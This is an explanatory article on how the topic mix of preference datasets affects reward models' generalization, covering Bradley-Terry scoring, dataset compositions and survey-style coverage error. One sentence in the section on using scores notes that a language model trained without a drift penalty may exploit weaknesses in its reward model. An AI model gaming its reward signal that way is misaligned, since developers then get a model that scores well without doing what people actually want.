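# Topic composition of preference datasets and how reward models generalize to other domains

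## What are preference data, reward models and domains?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons, each made up of a prompt to a language model, two responses to it, and a note of which response someone preferred. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives a score to any response to any prompt, and they use the scores to train or rank other language models. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It took hold because many things people want from an answer, such as tact or a lively plot, have no single correct version for a model to copy. Another reason is that people can often choose between two responses far more easily than they can write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

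### One comparison from start to finish

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. This single comparison holds very little information. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and only many other comparisons could show which of these differences mattered.

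Building a large dataset involves more steps, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows. A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA drew prompts from WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, two public collections of conversations with chatbots, and generated responses with 17 models, using two different models for each prompt. Three to five annotators then rated each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified the rating in a sentence or two. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped the pair if even those were too far apart, and otherwise averaged them. It released the pairs that came out as ties but didn't use them to train reward models. The result was 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. The team had also removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses at the start, so the dataset doesn't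 cover them, a kind of gap that survey statisticians call coverage error.

A model can also choose the better response, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, an earlier dataset. Models trained on those labels inherit GPT-4's mistakes, along with what Wang and colleagues describe as GPT-4's bias towards its own responses.

### How choices become scores

A reward model usually starts life as an ordinary pretrained language model. Developers remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number: the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

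P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that roughly 73 people in 100 would pick A. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. Each comparison contributes a loss of

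−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

and training adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring down the average over the dataset. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The push on the score difference is also larger for the surprising choice, in proportion 0.73 to 0.27. Because the loss is an average, a topic with 2% of the comparisons supplies 2% of its terms.

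Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability at 0.73. The added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, because responses are only compared with other responses to the same prompt. A score of 9 for a poem and 4 for a recipe therefore doesn't show which is better. For *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one open reward model over several public datasets. The average score was 12.08 for responses that annotators had *rejected* in Arena Human Preference, a set of votes by users of a chatbot comparison site, but −4.23 for responses that annotators had *preferred* in HH-RLHF, an older set of short replies. The older replies may well be worse, but these averages cannot establish that, and Chang and colleagues warn against using them to rank the datasets.

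Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study what a reward model learns when the Bradley-Terry assumption may not hold. They prove that minimising the training loss brings the model's choice probabilities as close to the true ones as the Bradley-Terry form allows, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If preferences run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), no set of scores can reproduce them, and training produces a compromise in which common pairs count for more. The best-fitting model recovers the true probabilities when suitable scores exist. But the guarantee covers only comparisons that the data distribution can produce. The loss does not constrain the scores beyond those comparisons, so the model's outputs there depend on how it generalizes.

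### What the scores are for

Some developers use the scores to rank candidate answers, but more often they use them to train a language model. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The scores' lack of a zero point doesn't matter here, because the algorithm only needs to compare responses to the same prompt.

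The choice of comparisons can change the final model a good deal. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct twice, once with a reward model built from the English part of their dataset and once with one built from the multilingual part. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the first run raised the score from 62.4 to 87.0 and the second only to 69.8. Each run also used the prompts from its own part of the dataset, so the choice of comparisons affected the scores through the prompts as well as the reward models.

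### Pairwise accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model scores the preferred response higher in comparisons kept out of its training. Random guessing gives 50%. The best of Wang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a public test that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety.

The measure is crude because it gives a reward model the same credit for a pair whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 5. A reward model also can't always reach 100%. If 73% of people prefer A, even a reward model with perfect scores will disagree with a randomly chosen annotator 27% of the time.

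A bigger problem for studying topics is that accuracy is an average over all the comparisons in a test, so it depends on the mix of topics. Suppose a test has 90% coding comparisons and 10% fiction, and a reward model gets 85% of the coding comparisons and 55% of the fiction comparisons right. Its overall accuracy is 82%, even though its accuracy on fiction is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The same model would score 70% if the test were split evenly between coding and fiction.

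### Ways of cutting a dataset into domains

Coding and fiction in that example are domains, which are groups of prompts that share a topic or task. A dataset's composition is the share of its comparisons that falls in each domain. Researchers choose how to divide a dataset into domains. They can divide it by topic (what the prompt is about, such as tax law or cardiology), by task (what the user wants done, such as summarising, debugging or translating), by language, or by the group of annotators who made the choice. A request in Korean to summarise a cardiology article, judged by a nurse in Seoul, can be classified in all four ways.

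Published datasets tend to mix topics, tasks and languages in one set of categories. HelpSteer3-Preference has four parts: General, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), Code and Multilingual. STEM is a topic, Code is closer to a task, and Multilingual refers to language. One company supplied the annotators for General, STEM and Code, and another supplied fluent speakers for Multilingual. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, and Code annotators needed software experience.

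Annotators of the General, STEM and Code parts mostly expressed clear preferences, while ratings in the Multilingual part clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies that annotated these parts may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the two responses differed less. Because the language and the company changed together, the dataset alone cannot show which of them caused the difference in ratings.

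### Source and target

The source is the distribution that the comparisons came from, and the target is the distribution on which the knowledge gained from them has to work. For example, a cook who has run an office canteen for a year knows fairly well which of two dishes the diners will pick. If the cook then caters a wedding, the canteen lunches are the source and the wedding is the target.

Under covariate shift, the mix of dishes changes but the preferences stay the same. The wedding menu might have more fish and less soup, for example, while the guests would still choose between any two dishes exactly as the office workers do. Under preference shift, the choices themselves differ. Office workers might prefer a salad to a roast because they have an afternoon of work ahead, while wedding guests prefer the roast, and another year of canteen lunches would not reveal this difference.

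Covariate shift for a reward model can come from the prompts (fewer about code, more about law) or from the responses. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from models that were popular in August 2024, and language models being trained today write rather differently.

Preference shift needs more care because the reward model takes the prompt as an input. Users may want a short answer to a medical question and a long one to a request for a story. One reward model can apply both rules because the prompt shows which is relevant, but it won't learn the rule for stories from comparisons on medical questions alone. The problem is harder when judges with different standards disagree about the same two responses to the same prompt, because no single set of scores can match conflicting verdicts.

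HelpSteer3-Preference probably contains an example. The team told its code annotators to look for sufficient comments and good coding style as well as the usual qualities. The coding parts of RM-Bench and of JudgeBench, another public test, measure only whether the code is correct. A reward model trained only on the Code comparisons got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs right, while one trained only on the STEM comparisons got 66.7%. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so the gap is just five pairs, but the STEM model also scored higher on RM-Bench, with 68.5% against 65.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference in standards may be the reason. If they are right, a dataset can contain many comparisons from a domain and still reflect the wrong standard for a particular use in that domain.

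### Where developers still use comparisons

This training no longer relies only on comparisons. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the model's output by matching the answer or running tests, and developers reward the model for passing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, contrasts these checks with preference tuning, where the judgment comes from a person or, more often, from a small network that predicts human preferences.

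Preference data is still used for open-ended work. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last of their eight training stages and reserve it for qualities that no program can verify. It raised their model's win rate on creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA sends each training sample either to a checking program or to a reward model. It also trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and with newly collected preference data, and then transfers the teacher's behaviour to the final model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve the company's models.

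AI systems now make many of the comparisons during training. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a large model analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of every pair of responses to a prompt before ranking the responses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training on pairwise rewards for creative writing without human preference data. People still compared the results, and they preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time.

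Open models, at least, take their human comparisons from a few datasets. HelpSteer3 and a subset of the Arena votes went into both the training data for the reward model of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and the RLHF data of Nemotron-Cascade 2. Chang and colleagues considered HelpSteer3, Arena and HH-RLHF as sources of prompts. A gap in one of these datasets can therefore affect several models.

Chang and colleagues were also limited by their reward model. HelpSteer3 offered more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score its prompts reliably, and the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. Prompts with complicated constraints and prompts for agents that use tools were unsuitable for the same reason. The team used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF instead. This was only one team with one reward model, and it could choose prompts that the reward model scored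 reliably. Users of the finished model will ask about whatever they like. The comparisons cover a few domains, but the reward model will score answers in every domain. How far can anyone trust its scores in domains with few comparisons, and on what grounds?

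## Which topics do existing preference datasets contain?

A domain that is scarce in one preference dataset may be common in another. The most detailed count of topics covers LMArena (called Arena since January 2026), the site that collected the Arena votes mentioned earlier. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two language models side by side, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad". *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the site's 140K release, which has 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

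### Sorting the LMArena prompts

The release tags prompts that involve code or mathematics but has no full set of topics, so Jung and colleagues built one. First, GPT-5 mini wrote a short English description of each prompt's topic. Without this step, prompts that share words tend to end up in the same group even when the users wanted different things. An embedding model then turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and the k-means algorithm sorted these lists into clusters. K-means assigns each prompt to the cluster with the nearest centre, and the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance.

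Using more clusters makes the topics more specific, but leaves fewer votes in each, which makes it harder to tell two models apart. Jung and colleagues tried six cluster counts between 100 and 600 and chose 400. They then used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, to propose ways to group the clusters into broader categories. Fully automatic grouping put broad and narrow categories on the same level, so the researchers revised the result by hand, adding 10% of the higher-level categories and moving 13% of the clusters. The finished hierarchy has 8 categories at the top, 53 in the middle and 400 at the bottom.

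Programming and AI make up about 30% of the prompts. Jung and colleagues infer that software developers and AI practitioners are heavily overrepresented among the site's voters compared with users in general. The other prompts range from physics and poetry to accounting, travel and home maintenance.

Some prompts hardly test anything. More than 1,000 are bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, even though the two answers often barely differed. In training, a greeting counts as much as a question about medicines. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appears 205 times.

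### Rankings that change with the topic

Jung and colleagues also ranked the models by win rate within each of the 53 middle categories and compared each ranking with the overall one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The lowest correlations were 0.60 for data processing and analysis, 0.70 for web frontend, and 0.76 for simple queries. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset made the overall top 20, but three made the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

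A topic's share of the dataset poorly predicts how much its ranking will differ from the overall one. Web frontend is one of the programming topics that dominate LMArena, yet its ranking differs from the overall ranking more than almost any other topic's. The ranking for home maintenance, which is not a core subject of the site, has a correlation above 0.93 with the overall ranking.

These correlations don't prove that people want different things in different domains. A model that handles tables well will win at data processing even if voters apply the same standard everywhere. A category with few votes also gives a noisy ranking, which lowers the correlation. Jung and colleagues smoothed the win rates to limit the noise, but smoothing can't remove it.

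Jung and colleagues checked votes on mathematics against correctness, using 2,143 problems on which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed about whether each response was right. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. When both responses were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, and Jung and colleagues suspect that the style of explanation swayed them. A reward model trained on thousands of mathematics comparisons can therefore learn a good deal about presentation.

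### HelpSteer3-Preference

LMArena's composition depends on who visits the site, while HelpSteer3-Preference's was largely chosen by the team that built it. HelpSteer3-Preference has 18,638 comparisons in General (46.0%), 8,857 in Code (21.9%), 8,063 in Multilingual (19.9%) and 4,918 in STEM (12.2%).

Wang and colleagues chose the prompts by stratified sampling, which means dividing a pool into groups and drawing from each group. They took the General and STEM prompts from WildChat, grouped by topic and prompt complexity. They took the Code and Multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, grouped by programming language or natural language. They used two pools because their previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had already drawn on ShareGPT but had left out code and languages other than English, so those prompts were still unused.

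Stratified sampling lets a team raise the share of a rare group or keep each group at its share in the pool. Wang and colleagues kept the shares of programming and natural languages roughly as they were in ShareGPT, so Python accounts for 38.2% of the Code part and R for 1.1%, which is fewer than 100 comparisons. Chinese accounts for 30.2% of the Multilingual part and Indonesian for 2.1%, or about 170 comparisons. A developer who reads only that one-fifth of the dataset is multilingual could easily overestimate how much it would help with Indonesian.

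Besides removing potentially unsafe material, the team limited conversations to 2,000 words of context, which rules out questions about long documents. It also dropped any pair for which even one annotator said neither response was valid. It excluded pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed because it took this to mean that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

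### Datasets with other origins

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to collect opinions on subjects that other datasets hardly cover. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Abortion, gender and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict came up significantly more often in the controversial conversations, while recipes, travel and popular culture were more common in the open-ended ones.

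Model rankings in PRISM also shifted with the topic. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial topics and poorly in free conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Kirk and colleagues give the difference in topics as one possible reason, along with PRISM's more varied participants and their different incentives.

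Community Alignment also focuses on recruiting a wide range of people, which doesn't guarantee a wide range of topics. The dataset contains almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) doesn't need clustering to identify its domains because its comparisons come from 18 Reddit forums, each with its own subject. Each comparison pairs two replies to the same post and treats the one that readers voted up more as preferred, after allowing for which reply appeared first. The dataset card (2023) lists 348,718 comparisons for training. Two forums on cooking and baking supply 26% of them, and AskDocs, where people ask doctors for advice, supplies 1.8%.

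*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) draws 63,967 prompts from six collections. The largest contributor is FLAN, a set of older language-processing tasks written as instructions. Knowing a prompt's source only slightly narrows down its topic, because a single source can cover many topics. ShareGPT, one of the six, includes prompts about both Python and poetry.

Two developers' papers describe earlier preference data that they did not release. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors label the prompts for the reward model behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Almost half the prompts asked for some kind of free text generation, and the list of categories did not include programming. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists coding as a separate category, with 7% of the comparisons, but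 82% are labeled "general English", which could cover topics as different as tax advice and love poems.

| Dataset | Basis of the categories | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT reward data (2022) | Task | Generation 45.6%, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6%, summarising 4.2%, other tasks 11.5% |
| SHP (2023) | Forum | Cooking and baking 25.7%, engineering 16.4%, legal advice 6.1%, medical advice 1.8%, 13 other forums 50.0% |
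| UltraFeedback (2023) | Source of prompt | FLAN 32.7%, ShareGPT 31.2%, Evol-Instruct 15.6%, UltraChat 15.5%, FalseQA 3.7%, TruthfulQA 1.3% |
| PRISM (2024), Kirk and colleagues | Instruction to participant | About a third each: free choice, personal values, controversy |
| Llama 3 preference data (2024) | Mixed | General English 82.0%, coding 6.9%, reasoning and tools 5.9%, multilingual 5.2% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), Wang and colleagues | Mixed | General 46.0%, code 21.9%, multilingual 19.9%, STEM 12.2% |
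| LMArena 140K (2025), Jung and colleagues | Topic, by clustering | Programming and AI about 30%, all other topics about 70% |

The rows use different kinds of categories, so readers can't always compare them directly. "Coding" in the Llama 3 data and "code" in HelpSteer3-Preference are probably close enough to compare, but "generation" in InstructGPT and "general" in HelpSteer3-Preference have little in common despite their similar names.

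### What people ask chatbots

Programming and AI have a 30% share on LMArena, about seven times programming's share of ChatGPT messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the best-known evidence on what people use chatbots for, used automated classifiers to sort a sample of conversations by topic. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in data up to the summer of 2025, when the LMArena votes were cast. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%.

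OpenAI has since released newer figures, based on a million messages a month, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. In September 2026, the largest category was practical guidance, at 28.1%, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Writing had fallen from 34.1% to 21.4% since July 2024. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that looking things up now has about the same share as writing, roughly one message in five. Technical help, which includes calculation and data analysis as well as programming, fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Requests involving images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. A reward model that takes only text as input can't judge images.

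Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI revised its figures for earlier months when it enlarged the sample. The new series therefore doesn't exactly match the 2025 study.

A more serious limitation is that ChatGPT's consumer plans cover only part of AI use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and states that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The fall in technical help may be partly due to programmers moving to other tools. In its March usage report, Anthropic (2026) observed that Claude users' coding tasks had moved from the chat website to the developer interface, though tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations still made up 35% of conversations on the website.

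LMArena's 30% looks unremarkable next to that 35%, and a company building a coding assistant might want even more programming. But the same votes contain far too much programming, and probably too little everyday advice, for a developer whose users resemble ChatGPT's consumers. No dataset has the right composition for every target. Giving some comparisons more weight than others can correct the mismatch, but only under conditions that a later section examines.

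### How far the shares depend on the method

Categories that sound alike can give very different numbers. In the June edition of its report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in chat and in Cowork, the company's tool for office tasks. This was about half the share in the March report, where Anthropic matched tasks to occupations. The different months and products may explain part of the gap, but the two methods would also classify some identical conversations differently. If a programmer asks how a database index works, the task is computing but the output is an explanation.

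Health shows even more clearly how a topic's measured share depends on how it is counted. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health and medicine made up 10.2% of conversations when a language model assigned each one a single main subject. The share was 22% when a classifier judged whether each conversation concerned health, with emotional support included. Both methods are reasonable, but a developer trying to match a dataset to real use would collect about twice as many health comparisons under the second.

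A topic's share also depends on whether conversations or messages are counted. The Rutgers team counts conversations, while OpenAI's monthly figures are based on messages. If a dataset had nine conversations about recipes with two messages each and one about a bug with 18 messages, programming would make up 10% of the conversations and 50% of the messages.

Topic percentages also depend on the clustering method. Kirk and colleagues used an algorithm that finds dense groups of similar prompts and leaves the others out. It produced 22 topics in PRISM but left 30% of the opening prompts without one. A topic with 7% of all prompts would have 10% of the prompts that received a topic, so a reader needs to know which total a percentage refers to. K-means instead assigns every prompt to the nearest cluster, even if it fits badly.

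Jung and colleagues tested their method by running it twice for each of the six cluster counts. They checked whether the same prompts landed in the categories whose rankings differed most, or least, from the overall ranking. The paired runs agreed on 86% of prompts, or 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is decent evidence that the ranking differences are real features of the data, but it doesn't directly measure how much the topic shares would change between runs.

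The manual revision gives a rough idea of how common classification errors are. The researchers moved 13% of the clusters to a different category, which is about one prompt in eight if those clusters were of average size. Errors on that scale could easily turn a 3% topic into a 4% topic, but they could not produce the gap between 30% and 4% for programming. The definitions could account for some of that gap, since LMArena's figure includes prompts about AI.

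### Where the skew comes from

LMArena, ShareGPT and WildChat all depend on people who chose to take part or to share their chats. ShareGPT's users shared theirs before April 2023, when chatbots were weaker and, as Wang and colleagues suggest, people may have asked them for simpler things. Kirk and colleagues describe the users behind WildChat and the Arena votes as narrow communities that lean towards coding and other tasks. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public conversation datasets as skewed towards casual use. Both descriptions can be true, because the same chats look more technical than the general public's but more casual than those of people who use Claude for their jobs.

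Hiring annotators replaces this self-selection with selection by who is available to hire. HelpSteer3-Preference has specialist subsets for the fields in which its vendors supplied qualified annotators, which did not include law. When annotators write their own prompts, their backgrounds affect the topics directly. In PRISM, older people talked more about elections and travel, and participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. Because the available crowd workers were concentrated in a few countries, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies for PRISM to stop those countries from dominating.

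Developers then reuse each other's prompts. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference all draw on ShareGPT. The later Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference combine earlier datasets, including HelpSteer2. Someone who merges several of these datasets for variety may be adding more samples from the same chats. If few ShareGPT users asked about pensions in early 2023, pensions will be scarce in all the samples.

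Filtering changes the mix of topics again. Removing unsafe prompts protects annotators and users, but it also removes borderline questions about drugs, weapons or self-harm, where a reward model's judgement matters a great deal. Removing pairs on which annotators disagree makes the labels more reliable, but it removes more examples from topics on which people tend to disagree. If annotators agree less about poems than about proofs, for example, the dataset loses a larger share of its poems.

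## What is coverage error, and does it apply to preference data?

The gaps described so far arise from who visits a site, which prompts a team draws from a pool, and what the team filters out afterwards. Survey statisticians have names for the errors from each source, and formulas for some of them.

### From the target population to the respondents

The framework is called total survey error. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) summarises the version that Robert Groves and colleagues set out in 2009. A survey starts from a target population, which is everyone the researchers want to describe. The researchers draw a sample from a frame, such as a telephone list or a population register, and some of the people in the sample become respondents.

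Coverage error occurs when the frame leaves out part of the target population or includes people who don't belong to it. Sampling error occurs because researchers question only some of the people in the frame, and nonresponse error occurs when those who reply differ from those who don't. If researchers weight the answers to correct these errors, the weights can introduce adjustment error. The answers can also be wrong. A question may measure something other than what the researchers intended, a respondent may misremember or lie, and staff may code a reply incorrectly.

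The *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election involved several of these errors (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023, *balance*). The magazine polled 10 million people, and about 2.4 million replied. It predicted a decisive win for Alfred Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won easily. The frame consisted of the magazine's readers, telephone lists and club membership lists, so it missed many poorer voters. Later research suggests that nonresponse contributed more to the wrong prediction than the frame did, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return their ballots.

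A larger sample reduces sampling error but not coverage error. The course notes *Total Survey Error framework* illustrate this with a firm's outdated list of ten employees, which includes two people who have left and omits two who have just joined. Average earnings are 1,515 on the list and 1,475 among the actual staff. The difference of 40 would remain even if a researcher surveyed everyone on the list.

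### How large the bias is

Let W be the share of the target population that the frame misses, C the average among the covered part and U the average among the uncovered part. The true average is (1 − W) × C + W × U, while a perfect survey of the frame gives C. Subtracting one from the other gives the coverage bias:

bias = W × (C − U)

Coverage bias is large only if the missing share is large and the missing people differ from the rest. *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020) used 402,578 telephone interviews to estimate the bias in an American health survey that reached only internet users. It found that 15.0% of adults had not been online in the previous month. Among adults online, 14.8% rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 38.2% of those offline. The bias was therefore 0.15 × (14.8 − 38.2), or −3.5 percentage points. Almost half of people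 aged 75 or older were offline, but the bias for smoking in that age group was only −1.3 points because smoking was uncommon both online and offline.

The same formula applies to a reward model's pairwise accuracy. Suppose 20% of the comparisons a reward model will face in use come from domains that its test data don't cover, and the model gets 80% of comparisons right in the covered domains and 62% in the uncovered ones. Its true accuracy is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 62 = 76.4%, but a test drawn from the frame gives 80%. The test overstates accuracy by 0.2 × (80 − 62) = 3.6 points.

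For someone who only asks about the uncovered domains, the reward model is 18 points less accurate than its test result. The developer can't calculate the 3.6-point bias from the test, because it contains no comparisons from the uncovered domains, where accuracy is 62%. But the developer can try a range of values for that accuracy. If it were 50%, no better than guessing, the test would overstate overall accuracy by 6 points, and if it were 80%, there would be no bias. The US Office of Management and Budget suggests analyzing this bias whenever a survey excludes more than 15% of its population, according to *Impact of methodological "shortcuts" in conducting public health surveys*. The 20% excluded in the example would exceed that threshold.

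Often a group is not missing altogether but only less likely to appear. Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026), in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample*, describe Uruguay's 2023 census, which missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In the capital, Montevideo, it missed about 18% of people in the lowest socioeconomic group and about 3% in the highest. For such cases they give a second formula, in which φ is each person's chance of being counted and y is the quantity of interest:

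bias ≈ covariance of φ and y ÷ average φ

The covariance is positive when people with high values of y are more likely to be counted. In the reward model example, suppose the neglected 20% did appear in the test, but at a quarter of the rate of everything else. The measured accuracy would then be 78.9%, 2.5 points too high.

### Why more comparisons of the same kind do not help

If a developer doubles a dataset by collecting more data in the same way, every φ doubles. The covariance and the average φ then both double, so the bias doesn't change. But the margin of error shrinks, so the developer becomes more confident in an estimate that is just as biased.

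Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found this problem in surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used an identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018, which splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

The data quality factor, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's value and whether that person is in the data. The middle factor measures data quantity, where n is the number of responses and N is the population size. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the values, which Meng treats as the difficulty of the problem. If everyone gave the same answer, σ would be zero and one respondent would be enough.

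Bradley and colleagues compared three surveys with official vaccination counts. A survey of Facebook users received about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse received about 75,000 per round. Axios-Ipsos, an online panel that recruits by post and gives tablets to members without internet access, had about 1,000. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios-Ipsos by 4.2.

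A tiny correlation is enough to produce errors of this size. With 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the quantity factor is about 32. When about half the population is vaccinated, σ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 then gives an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points, which is about the typical error of a simple random sample of ten people. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were worth fewer than ten randomly chosen ones for estimating the vaccination rate. This figure accounts for bias, while the usual effective sample size measures only the precision lost through unequal weights.

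In Meng's identity, a larger n shrinks the quantity factor, which would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same. But when a survey recruits four times as many people in the same way, the quantity factor roughly halves while ρ roughly doubles, so the error stays about the same. Another 135,000 votes from LMArena would likewise show more precisely what its visitors prefer on the subjects they bring up, but those subjects would be no more like everyone else's.

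In *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier draft, Reinhart and Tibshirani point out a weakness in the vaccine comparison. They helped run the Facebook survey. The two larger surveys asked whether the respondent had received the vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received it, and offered "Yes, I have" as one of several answers. Some unvaccinated people may have found the Axios-Ipsos question easier to answer honestly, so part of the gap between the surveys could come from the wording. Meng's identity can't separate that part from the rest. Reinhart and Tibshirani still agree that their survey overestimated vaccination and that size doesn't guarantee accuracy.

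Bradley and colleagues also warn that when people collect data in stages and the biases accumulate, the first stage that makes the data unrepresentative usually matters most, because it acts on the largest population. HelpSteer3-Preference carefully drew prompts from ShareGPT, but ShareGPT's users had already decided which chats to share.

### Prompts, responses and annotators

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that people who collect labels for AI training should learn from survey research. A labeler who sees a prompt and a set of answer options is very like someone filling in a web survey. Both tasks need accurate answers from a suitable mix of people.

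Eckman and colleagues are mainly concerned with who does the labeling. Selection bias arises when people who are more likely to take part are also more likely to give a particular label. For example, a keen cyclist may be more willing to label photographs of blocked bike lanes, and also more likely to see a violation in them. Of the workers who labeled data for InstructGPT, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Eckman and colleagues worry that such a group may not share the views of the people who use the model or are affected by it. They leave open which of these two populations labelers should represent.

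A comparison also contains a prompt and two responses, so the survey chain applies at three layers:

| Survey term | Prompts | Responses | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Everything users will ask | Every answer the reward model will have to score | Everyone whose preferences should count |
| Frame | A pool such as ShareGPT | Whatever the chosen language models can produce | Workers a company can supply, or a site's visitors |
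| Sample | Prompts drawn from the pool | Two responses per prompt | People who receive a given pair |
| Respondents | Prompts that survive filtering | Responses that annotators accept as valid | People who give a usable rating |

A dataset can look adequate at each layer and still miss much of the target. If the frames cover 80% of the prompts, 80% of the responses and 80% of the annotators, and the gaps are independent, they cover only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the combinations. A dataset might include medical questions and have doctors among its annotators without any doctor having judged a medical question.

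Many prompts come from websites, and Sen and colleagues adapted the survey framework to this kind of data. Their "platform coverage error" is the mismatch between a site's users and the target population. Their "platform affordances error" arises when a site's design changes what people do there. For example, a site that shows two competing answers may encourage visitors to set puzzles, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", rather than ask for something they need, as they would elsewhere. Sampling posts or prompts rather than people also gives very active users too much influence, since someone who posts 50 times counts 50 times as much as someone who posts once.

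Frames can include too much as well as too little. UltraFeedback's language-processing exercises may resemble few of the requests that a chatbot's users make.

The survey analogy is weaker for responses. The people a poll misses don't change in reaction to the poll, but a language model's answers change as it is trained to raise its score, and they can end up unlike any in the comparisons.

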